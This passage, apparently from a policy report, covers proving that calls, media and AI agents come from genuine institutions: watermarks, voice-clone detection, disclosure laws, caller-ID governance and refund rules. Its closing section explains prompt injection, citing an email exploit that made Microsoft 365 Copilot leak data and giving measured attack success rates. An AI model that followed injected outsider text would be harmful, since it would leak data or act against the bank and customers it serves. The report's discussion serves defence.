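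The same format can record either that an AI tool made a video or which organisation the video comes from. The maker of an AI video tool can sign a record stating that its tool made a clip, but this doesn't show which organisation, if any, the user works for. To connect a video to the tax office, the record needs a signature from the office or from someone it has visibly authorised.

Text is harder to sign this way. Young and colleagues note that C2PA records work only for text in formats that can hold them, such as PDF and Office documents. Text messages and chat replies cannot hold them. Text watermarks also work poorly on short passages, and most messages from a bank are short.

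### What a watermark adds

A watermark is a faint pattern within a sound or picture, which software can find but people don't notice. The maker of an AI voice tool can add one to everything the tool produces. Because the pattern is part of the sound, it can survive when an app converts a recording to another format and drops the attached record.

Watermarks carry very little information. The watermarks Chernin and Fetaya (2026) compared in *CRAW* held 10 to 20 bits, enough for about 1,000 to a million different values. A common type of digital signature needs 512 bits. A watermark of this size can identify a voice tool or point to an entry in a database, but it can't contain a signature that proves who sent the message.

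Young and colleagues therefore recommend linking watermarks to signed records, so that software can use the watermark to find the record. They examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprinting, which compares a file with a database of known files. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them required the file's hash to match the signed hash.

An ordinary phone call can't meet this requirement. An exact copy of a file keeps its record and its hash, but a phone network transmits a compressed stream of sound without the attached record. Even if the watermark survives and leads to the right record, the hash of what the customer hears will not match. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) reports that version 2.3 of the standard can sign live broadcasts. This could help authenticate a televised government statement, but it doesn't provide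 a way to attach the record to a phone call.

### How well marks survive

Chernin and Fetaya tested their own watermark, CRAW, and five earlier ones on 2,620 clips of read speech. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips, then processed the marked clips as calls and online platforms often do. The scores below combine missed marks with false alarms, and range from 0 (the detector found no marks) to 1 (perfect).

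| Processing | Five earlier watermarks | CRAW |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to 8 kHz, the usual rate for phone calls | 0.738 to 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Heavy MP3 compression | 0.000 to 0.885 | 0.994 |
| Compression by a neural network | 0.000 to 0.252 | 0.987 |
| Added noise, then noise suppression | 0.000 to 0.863 | 0.991 |

The low sampling rate of phone calls does little damage on its own, but other routine processing can destroy a mark. CRAW did much better, though its designers chose the tests and trained it on some similar distortions. Its score fell to 0.826 in the hardest test. It also adds about 150 milliseconds of processing per clip, which could matter for an agent that must reply immediately. Chernin and Fetaya simulated each kind of processing separately and did not test on a real phone network, where several kinds can affect the same call.

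A watermark trained to survive one type of compression may not survive another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found large differences in robustness depending on which neural compressor the researchers used in training. A bank could test its watermark on the networks it knows, but it can't control the customer's equipment.

Marks on files also have to reach viewers through the platforms that show the files. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 audit in which Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%.

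Some of the failures came from companies using different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so reliable labelling is possible when the toolmaker and the platform support the same mark. The audits covered AI-generated images and videos, so they don't show how often platforms would keep a record signed by a tax office.

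### How well people recognise cloned voices

A customer who hears an unmarked cloned voice may try to judge it by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people do this using clones of 220 speakers. One group heard pairs of clips and, when a real voice was paired with its clone, thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. A second group judged single clips and correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The clips were clean recordings averaging about five seconds. Longer clips were easier to judge, so customers might do better in a real conversation, but phone audio is worse and a caller who claims to be stopping a theft is distracting.

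*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest recent test, an online game in which 1,768 people judged real clips and fakes from 138 systems. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. That is plausible, but at least two of the three sources of real speech in the new game appeared after 2021, so some of the fall may have occurred because the recordings were harder to judge. Players also chose to take part, knew that many clips were fake and learned the answer after each round.

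Other studies point to the opposite bias. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to label clones as human. Accuracy also varies widely between experiments. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies report 60% to 80%, but one found 42% among university students. That review cites evidence that training can help, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training made no difference to listeners' judgements.

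In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants tried to tell AI voices from human ones in clips scripted from typical scam calls, including one about bank fraud. They were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and the AI voices were generic, not cloned. But all 16 clips were scam calls, and people had recorded half of them, so a listener who identified every AI voice correctly would still have labelled eight scams as human speech without learning whether to trust them.

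### Why detectors do worse on live calls

Software does better than people on recorded clips. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time, although its accuracy fell to 83.7% for one common type of speech generator.

Phone lines remove some of the evidence that detectors use. *SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.25% on high-quality audio, meaning that at one setting the system missed 1.25% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.25% of real speech. The rate was 5.05% through a simulated phone channel, which discards all sound above 4 kHz. The two tests used different speakers and different voice generators, so the phone channel may not explain the whole gap.

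*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual test data are also too easy. Detectors can learn irrelevant features of a dataset, such as patterns of silence, and then fail on calls that lack them. The Microsoft team had 80 people around the world make staged calls to call-centre agents, some with their own voices and some with AI voices. Detectors trained only on standard data did much worse on these calls. Adding more realistic training data helped more than using a larger model. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real speech, the team's preferred system caught 88.2% of fakes in one set of calls and 76.3% in another. The two sets differed in how the fake audio entered the phone.

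These are good results for a difficult test, but cloned voices may be rare among the calls a customer gets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls use one. At the 88.2% rate, the detector would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 real voices, so fewer than half of its warnings would be right. People as accurate as Müller and Choong's players would catch 71 and wrongly suspect about 3,550 real voices. These counts exclude calls from banks' own AI agents, which a good detector should also flag.

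Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, point out that every new device, type of compression and voice generator combines with all the existing ones, so the conditions a detector faces multiply faster than researchers can collect data. In the results they analysed, conversational speech was consistently among the hardest to protect. They advise against relying on detection alone for high-stakes decisions. Young and colleagues add that people trust a detector more when it is more accurate, so its remaining mistakes can do more harm.

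In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try instead to prove that a caller is human. The caller's phone emits sound too high to hear and records its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw. Software combines these reflections with the speech to create a watermark, and an app on the other phone checks that the voice and the movements match. The prototype adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay, and the team tested it with 22 speakers on eight phone models. Both people need the app. The check shows that a live person is speaking, but not whom that person works for. A bank's AI agent would fail the check because it has no moving mouth or jaw to reflect the sound.

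### Disclosure laws in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rules. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not the disclosure rules. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* counts four obligations in the article. The table summarises them and shows how they would probably apply to a bank's phone agent.

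| Obligation | Who has to comply | Bank's phone agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Provider of the AI system | Applies |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Provider of the AI system | Applies as far as technically feasible |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Organisation using the system | Applies if the agent analyses callers in these ways |
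| Disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest | Organisation using the system | Could apply if the agent imitates a real person's voice |

Providers with systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes had no grace period. The European Commission has published guidelines, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a voluntary code of practice on marking. It is too early to measure the rules' effect on impersonation.

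In the United States, the main federal rule is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" and generally requires the recipient's consent. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. The ruling became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. The FCC also proposed in 2024 that callers disclose their use of AI, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

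The FCC's existing rules require artificial-voice messages to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. This comes closer to disclosing an institution's identity than an AI label does, but an impostor can give a bank's name. Penalties depend on finding the people involved. Barrington and colleagues report that the political consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024 was fined $6 million and Lingo Telecom $1 million.

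South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell users clearly when AI has generated a voice, image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality, with some exceptions. California's AI Transparency Act focuses more on files. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it would require providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in content and offer a public tool for detecting them from August. Large platforms are due to start showing information about content's origin in January 2027, and from 2028 makers of cameras and recorders must offer the option of adding origin records. Young and colleagues object that the law calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which current technology can't fully provide.

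These laws mainly bind companies that regulators can identify. An honest bank will label its agent, but a fraudster may claim to be human and use a tool that doesn't mark its output. Disclosure therefore doesn't help customers recognise the bank, though it can still be useful to them because they may want to speak to a person or double-check what an AI agent tells them.

### Signing official announcements

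The case for signing is stronger when an organisation publishes recordings and documents. If a central bank signs its announcements, a newsroom can check the file without relying on fraudsters to label their fakes or judging whether the governor's voice sounds right. A signature also protects against someone dismissing a real recording as fake, and Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against that. Some proposed laws would require state agencies to attach origin records to all the media they publish.

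The main objection is that people may start to treat anything unsigned as false. Much genuine material will have no signature, including old recordings, notices from small agencies and videos by witnesses to human rights abuses, who may lack the equipment or a safe way to identify themselves. Young and colleagues share this concern and recommend research on how to display results without discrediting such material. The risk is greater if Müller and Choong are right that people already distrust real speech. As with verified names on calls, a missing mark means little until nearly all genuine senders use one.

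An organisation can reduce this risk by making a narrow promise. A tax office could announce that it signs every video statement from a given date and keeps the originals on its website. People would then have a reason to check an unsigned video attributed to the office, but no reason to doubt a bystander's recording just because it is unsigned. The promise works only if the office keeps it during emergencies, when staff may be tempted to publish first and sign later.

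C2PA also works less well for plain text. The false bitcoin announcement on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's hijacked X account was a short post, which couldn't have carried a C2PA record. For C2PA to help, the agency would have had to attach a signed document to every important announcement, and readers would have had to notice when one was missing.

Signing also adds little when people watch the video on the tax office's own website, where they already have good evidence of who published it. They need the signature more when a copy reaches them through a social platform or messaging app, but those services may drop the record or not display it. Until the services keep such records reliably, journalists and investigators who can obtain the original file will probably benefit more than the public.

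## Who vouches, who revokes and who pays

A caller ID signature, a registered sender name or an agent's credential is only as reliable as the body that decides who may have one. That body must also be willing to expel members who misuse theirs, even when expulsion would put them out of business. If it keeps a bad member, someone else, such as the victim or the victim's bank, usually pays for the resulting fraud.

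### A board of phone companies

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA) sets the rules for US caller ID signing, and iconectiv applies them when it issues the tokens that phone companies need to get certificates. A board of 12 volunteers runs the STI-GA. Trade groups for cable, mobile, rural and internet phone companies choose most of the members, and AT&T, Comcast and Google also have seats, according to STI-GA's *Comments of the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority* (2026). Banks, consumer groups and government agencies have no seats. Phone companies pay for the system through fees that range in 2026 from $450 for the smallest to $97,500 for the largest.

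Companies lose their tokens over fees and paperwork far more often than over false attestations. According to the STI-GA's review of 2025, iconectiv revoked 99 tokens that year for unpaid fees and another 99 because companies had not supplied the revenue data used to set the fee. Sixty of these companies later complied and got their tokens back. The STI-GA told the FCC of only eight investigations that state attorneys general had brought to it over the years. It expelled one company permanently and suspended another, which it expelled after the FCC also took action. The other six corrected their signing.

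The FCC said in its May 2026 notice that the STI-GA had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except over fees or data. The STI-GA calls this inaccurate and cites the first expulsion. But one or two expulsions are very few for a system with more than 1,900 phone companies, given how many illegal calls carry an A-level attestation.

### Why so few companies are expelled

In December 2024 the FCC issued an order to remove more than 2,000 filings from its robocall database. Tokens depend on a listing there, so the order could have led to mass expulsions. The STI-GA and iconectiv compared the FCC's list with their own and found only 52 candidates for removal. By the end of 2025, seven companies had faced revocation.

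Most of the gap arose before anyone had to decide whether to expel a company. The 52 candidates are less than 3% of the 2,000, so most companies on the FCC's list had probably never held a token. STI-GA gives several reasons for the remaining candidates. Some had let one filing lapse because they had another under the name of an owner or affiliate. Mergers had made some filings redundant, and other companies quickly filed again and satisfied the FCC. STI-GA does not say how many cases each reason explains. Its *SPC Token Revocation Policy* (2026) now has a separate procedure for companies that the FCC removes by order.

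Some caution in revoking tokens is reasonable, because a phone company that loses its token can no longer comply with federal signing rules. The FCC (2021) therefore gave companies the right to appeal a revocation to the agency, though none had done so by May 2026.

US antitrust law also gives the STI-GA a reason to be cautious about expelling companies. Its board members compete with those companies, and a joint decision to exclude a competitor can be an illegal boycott. The STI-GA wants to apply only objective rules, and opposes an FCC proposal to deny tokens to companies that seem "unlikely to comply". It thinks the FCC should check companies before listing them in its database, which currently accepts every filing.

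Forty-nine State Attorneys General (2026) support stricter vetting by the STI-GA, and their evidence shows that existing filings prove little. They sent subpoenas to the addresses that phone companies had given in the FCC's database. Many came back as undeliverable, and some reached people who had never heard of the company. After a court banned one man from the robocall business, he set up at least two more companies that carried illegal robocalls and named his stepfather, a home inspector, as chief executive. Other phone companies still accepted his calls.

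The STI-GA relies on the FCC's database, and the FCC expects the STI-GA to keep bad companies out, so it may be that no one has checked whether an applicant is genuine. The attorneys general suggest adding regulators and consumer groups to the STI-GA's board and involving them in decisions to issue and revoke tokens. This would answer the antitrust objection better than asking competitors to judge one another more harshly, but someone would still have to pay for the checks.

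The FCC can also exclude a company itself from US networks. Law360's *FCC Boots Call Provider From US Networks Over Robocalls* reports that the agency blocked a Denver company that had never resolved the FCC's concerns about illegal robocalls.

### How browser makers withdraw trust

On the web, browser makers decide which certification authorities to trust and when to withdraw that trust. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*, a practitioner's review of past cases, reports one withdrawal about every 1.23 years.

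Google requires each authority on Chrome's list to give users value that exceeds the risk of keeping it, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. It had earlier decided to block certificates from Entrust, a large and long-established authority. The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move* lists Google's reasons, including late incident reports, broken commitments and a failure to address the causes of errors.

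Browser makers have several advantages over the STI-GA. Most do not compete with the authorities they judge, although Google runs a certification authority. Authorities must report their mistakes in public, so outsiders can follow the evidence. Browser makers can also stop trusting only the certificates issued after a cut-off date. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025) reports that certificates issued by 31 July 2025 were not affected, which gave website owners time to switch.

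Withdrawing certificates already in use is much harder. In 2024 a configuration error affected more than 6,450 certificates issued by a Taiwanese government certificate authority that Chunghwa operates. Industry rules gave Chunghwa five days to revoke them, but it missed the deadline because the certificates belonged to many different agencies, Digitimes reports.

The comparison with phone signing is inexact, because a phone-signing certificate identifies the phone company, not the caller. The closest equivalent to Entrust is therefore a phone company that gives false A-level attestations. The FCC knows of no phone-signing certification authority that the STI-GA has suspended or removed. Removing one might achieve little, because its customers could move to another, as the customers of one authority did when it closed in 2025.

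### Who bears the loss

Refund rules affect how hard companies try to prevent impersonation. If an impostor posing as a bank persuades a customer to send money, whether the customer gets a refund depends on where they live.

| Place | Who usually bears the loss | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The customer's bank and the bank that received the money, half each | Payments abroad or to crypto exchanges, and losses above £85,000 |
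| Singapore | The customer, because the loss-sharing rules cover only payments the customer did not authorise | Most "safety account" scams |
| EU, from about 2028 | The customer's bank, if the impostor posed as that bank | Impostors who pose as anyone else |
| US | The customer | No general right to a refund for a payment the customer made |

The UK rule took effect in October 2024 and covers many kinds of scam, as long as the victim was deceived into making the payment. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer ignored the required standard of caution, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim. The largest change was for banks that receive stolen money, which now pay half of each refund. If such a bank spent £100,000 on checks that kept £300,000 of scam payments out of its accounts, it would now save £150,000 in refunds, compared with nothing under the old arrangements. Phone companies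 pay no share of refunds, so a phone company that prevented the same loss would still save nothing.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not reduce theirs at all.

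Frontier Economics takes this pattern as evidence that the rule worked, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most. That is plausible, and several firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds led them to invest. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The figures also combine all scams of this type, so they do not show the effect on impersonation.

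Fraudsters may also have shifted to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Scam payments to foreign accounts rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics estimates the rule's annual net benefit at £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs. If it adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and attributes the whole rise in payments abroad to the rule, the estimate ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

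The share of losses refunded to victims rose from 54% to 65%, and firms refund 97% for claims that the reimbursement rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts total refunds at £249.6 million over 12 months. It has seen no sign that refunds make people reckless, as some had predicted. This is weak reassurance, because only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rule, and the rest are unlikely to have become careless because of it.

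The main criticism of the rule is that only payment firms pay. Phone companies and online platforms owe nothing, even though about 31% of UK fraud losses come from scams that start with a call or text and 30% from scams that start on a platform.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect on 16 December 2024, sets duties for mobile operators as well as banks and other payment firms (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). According to IMDA, the bank pays first if it has breached a duty, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If the bank has met its duties, a mobile operator that has breached one of its own, such as filtering scam texts, pays instead. If both have met their duties, neither pays under the framework.

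These duties tell each company clearly what to do but give it little reason to do more. The framework covers phishing through fake websites and links, where the fraudster obtains the customer's login details and makes the payment. It excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it does not help most people who move their savings after a call from someone posing as an official. No figures on payouts appear to have been published. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) includes a question from a member of parliament about whether the authority would review banks' responsibility for fraud that takes only seconds.

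The EU agreed on new payment services rules in November 2025. When someone impersonates a bank, the bank will have to refund the customer's full loss, provided the customer tells the police and the bank (TechRadar, *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees*). Online platforms will sometimes have to repay the bank (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). This gives banks a direct financial reason to prevent impersonation, but a customer deceived by a false tax official would have no claim under this provision. According to Sartor and Orban's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), the full Parliament still had to vote on the final text. Clifford Chance expects most of the rules to apply from the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026).

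In the United States, if an impostor tricks a customer into revealing a passcode and uses it to make a transfer, federal law generally treats the transfer as unauthorised and requires the bank to refund it. If the impostor tricks the customer into making the transfer, the bank usually doesn't have to refund it. Since 2023 the payment network Zelle has required its banks to refund some victims of impostors, but it has not published the full criteria. The federal consumer finance regulator sued Zelle's operator and three large banks over fraud in December 2024, then dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued the operator in August 2025.

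### When an organisation answers for its own AI

Refund rules for scams don't apply when a company's own AI gives a customer false information. The best-known such case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer also linked to a page where the airline ruled out giving the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada later refused the claim.

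Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal awarded compensation for a careless false statement and did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a contract. Its decisions also do not bind other courts. The case is nonetheless often cited as proof that companies are bound by their chatbots' promises.

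Some later decisions also treat companies as responsible for what their software publishes, though they concern false statements about third parties rather than promises to customers. Two weeks after *Moffatt*, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service liable for a false notice about a company, even though software had published it without human review. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement that its chatbot, Grok, had posted about a campaign group.

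The question is harder when a bank's agent exceeds its permissions, such as by promising to waive a late fee. In many countries, an organisation is bound by its representative's promise if the organisation's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the representative had the authority to make it. A credential listing the agent's permissions could therefore work against the customer, because the bank could argue that anyone who read it would have known that the agent could not waive fees. Lawmakers or banks could prevent this by making the limits binding on the customer only if the phone displayed them clearly during the call.

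People who deal with governments may have less protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled that a government insurance agency did not have to pay farmers for a lost crop, even though its representative had wrongly told them the crop was covered. The court held that anyone who deals with the government must find out whether its representative has the authority claimed. A taxpayer who relies on a tax office's AI agent could lose for the same reason. Checkable permissions are therefore more valuable for a government's agents than for a bank's.

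### What the US impersonation rule covers

The FTC's rule against impersonating government and businesses has been in force since April 2024. It prohibits posing as a government agency or business, or falsely claiming a connection with one, in a way likely to affect people's decisions. It applies regardless of the method, so it covers a fraudster who forges a phone number, registers a similar domain or has an AI agent make the calls.

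The rule mainly affects remedies. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of recovering money for victims, but the FTC can still seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court when someone breaks a specific rule such as this one. It brought only five cases under the rule in the first year, though it gets hundreds of thousands of reports. Many impostors are also abroad, where a US judgment is hard to enforce.

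The rule does not require a bank to authenticate itself, refund a victim or answer for its own agent's mistakes. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to people who impersonate individuals, and asked whether companies that supply the means of impersonation should be liable. Such liability could cover sellers of voice-cloning tools who know or should know that a customer is using them to impersonate someone. The FTC does not appear to have adopted either change.

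### Who should run a register of AI agents

Phones can recognise agents from unfamiliar organisations only if someone keeps a list of trusted organisations or of the bodies that issue credentials to them. A government, an industry group or a platform company such as Apple or Google could keep this list.

Governments already register companies and license banks. They can make registration compulsory and punish people who lie to get registered, and an organisation they exclude can usually go to court. Singapore's register of sender names shows that government registration can work for text messages.

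But a government may exclude organisations for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC's November 2026 vote against Chinese phone companies was aimed at espionage as well as scam calls. That may be justified, but the same power over AI agents would let a government silence a foreign charity or news organisation. A register that phones queried during every call would also let officials track people's contacts. A public register can also stop working. During the 2025 US government shutdown, iconectiv could not approve new phone companies because it depends on FCC databases.

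An industry group can bring technical knowledge, operate across borders and grow quickly. The STI-GA's system added more than 550 phone companies in 2025 without public funding. But its members are reluctant to expel one another, and the banks and customers who suffer from false attestations have no vote. A group more willing to exclude companies could use strict rules or high fees to keep out smaller rivals.

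Apple and Google could add an identity check to billions of phones through a software update, and browser makers have shown that a platform can expel a failing authority. But an organisation that a platform removes may have no alternative. Both companies also offer their own AI assistants and might favour agents that work with them. A platform can change the meaning of a mark overnight, as Twitter did when it started selling its verification badge. A platform that handled every check could also track people, just as a government could.

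Dividing the work would limit each of these risks. Several competing issuers could check organisations, and a public authority could set minimum standards and hear appeals. Platforms would have to accept every approved issuer unless they published evidence against it. Downloadable status lists would keep individual calls private. The company identifier system behind the vLEI already has some of these features. Many issuers compete, and a non-profit foundation runs the system, overseen by a committee of public authorities.

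The issuers would also need a reason to be careful. An STI-GA board member might now worry that a company the board expels will sue, but has little to fear from the victims of a company it keeps, so keeping the company is the safest choice. The STI-GA wants broad legal protection if the FCC gives it new duties. That makes sense for expulsions made in good faith, but if the protection also covered careless admissions, victims would bear the losses.

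EU law offers a model for admissions. An issuer of "qualified" certificates, which meet the EU's strictest standards, is liable for damage it causes through negligence and must prove that it was not negligent. Applying this rule to AI agents would make a bank's credential more expensive and might deter small issuers. A cap on each claim, like the UK's £85,000, would keep the risk insurable.

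## How identity systems for AI agents would fail

Even a careful issuer cannot guarantee that an agent with a valid credential will say the right thing to a customer. There is no public system of agent credentials to study yet, so predictions about how one would fail are mostly inferred from phone, email and web authentication. But agents in other jobs have already failed in ways that no signature can prevent.

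The table follows a credential through its life cycle. The last column is inferred, because nobody appears to have tested these measures together in a public system for agents.

| Step | What could go wrong | Known failure that suggests it | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | An impostor registers under a real organisation's name or a similar one | Phone companies gave false addresses in the FCC's database | Checks against company registers, and a public log of new members |
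| Issue | The issuer creates a weak key or loses control of a good one | eMudhra's weak issuing keys in 2026 | Protected hardware, and limits on whom each issuer may vouch for |
| Delegation | Authority passes through so many agents that nobody can trace it | Phone companies sign calls for resellers' unknown customers | A signed record of every link |
| Presentation | A thief uses a stolen credential | Thieves used tokens from the Drift chat agent in 2025 | Proof that the holder also has the secret key |
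| Checking | Software skips a step, or the customer misses the result | Many programs ignore withdrawn certificates | Automatic checks by the phone |
| Action | A genuine agent makes a harmful or false request | Mail from hacked accounts passes DMARC | Narrow permissions that other software enforces |
| Revocation | A credential still works after the bank withdraws it | Companies blocked eMudhra's certificates on different days | Short lifetimes and fast block lists |

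### False members and weak keys

The web has a partial remedy for false enrolment. The makers of major browsers expect certification authorities to record website certificates in public logs, so a bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested. An agent system could log the credentials that issuers give to organisations in the same way. It should not publish the credential for each call, because that could reveal whom the bank was phoning. A log exposes an issuer's mistake only after it has happened and only if somebody checks the log.

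Enrolment can go wrong inside the bank too. Staff may register an agent for a trial, or let a supplier register one, and forget to remove it. If its credential still works, the agent could continue to contact customers. Email has a similar problem with forgotten newsletter suppliers.

The issuing step failed at eMudhra, an Indian certification authority that major browsers trusted. In October 2026 a researcher reported that outsiders could work out the secret keys behind eight of its issuing certificates. One key was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* reports that the company blamed a script error and found no evidence of misuse. eMudhra then left the global web certificate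 business.

Anyone who had worked out one of those keys could have issued a certificate for any website. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, contrasts this with the theft of a single site's key, which lets a thief pose only as that site. The same hierarchy would apply to agents:

- An issuer's key could create false agents for any organisation, unless phones limited which organisations that issuer may vouch for.
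- A bank's signing key could create false agents for that bank.
- An agent's own key would work only until its current credentials expired.

Issuers' keys therefore need the most protection. Hardware that generates and stores keys would make theft harder and should prevent errors like eMudhra's, if staff cannot bypass it.

### Authority that nobody can trace

Suppose Example Bank's fraud team asks its call agent to find out whether a customer made a payment. The call agent passes the job to a supplier's scheduling agent, which hires a translation agent from a third company to speak to the customer. If each agent passes on only its own permission, the translation agent can prove who hired it but not that the job began at the bank. If the customer complains, the bank can use its log to trace the job only as far as the supplier.

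Phone companies already have this difficulty when they sign calls for resellers. Small gaps in the records also add up over a chain of hand-offs. If each hand-off has a 99% chance of leaving a complete record, a chain of five has a complete record about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). A bank making 10,000 calls a day through such chains could not fully trace about 490 of them.

Complete records may not be enough either, because they do not prevent the drift from an owner's intent that readers of NIST's August post described. For example, "find out whether the customer made this payment" could become "resolve the disputed payment", and then "protect the customer's money". Software can check that no agent has wider permissions than the agent before it, but it cannot check as reliably that a goal in ordinary language has stayed the same.

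SpruceID wants every agent's chain of delegation to lead back to a responsible legal person. The bank could also limit the number of hand-offs and send its original signed request along the whole chain, so that software at the end can compare the final action with that request. Suppliers should not be able to edit the records, since they may have reason to hide a mistake. Booth and colleagues listed tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and intent among their open questions.

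A valid credential could make it harder for the customer to notice a broken chain. The phone shows the bank's name, and nothing suggests that the speaker belongs to a company the bank may never have dealt with.

### Stolen credentials and skipped checks

In August 2025 thieves used stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The tokens worked for the thieves because they were genuine. NIST warns that credentials often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Requiring a fresh signature, as in the earlier bank example, guards against the use of stolen tokens unless the thief also obtains the agent's secret key.

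The recipient's software can also fail without visible signs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site about the incident, notes that many programs do not use revocation data and needed an update to stop trusting the affected certificates.

Phones of different makes and ages would probably vary in the same way. A fault in the status service would create the same dilemma as in Android's verified financial calls. A separate "could not check" message is one possible solution, though many customers might overlook it.

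### Genuine agents that outsiders mislead

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on, including text or speech from outsiders, as the same kind of input, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The credential shows which agent is making a request but not whose instructions it is following, so a misled agent's requests pass every check. The closest precedent is a hacked mailbox, but a misled agent may leave no suspicious login for the bank to notice.

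In June 2025 researchers disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Measured attack success rates vary with the agent and the attacker. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without new defences and 11.2% with them. By November it reported about 1% for a newer model. In a public competition that year, people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. None of these tests covered a bank's phone agent, and models have changed since.

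A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if outsiders can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A bank therefore has to watch for repeated attempts as well as block individual ones.

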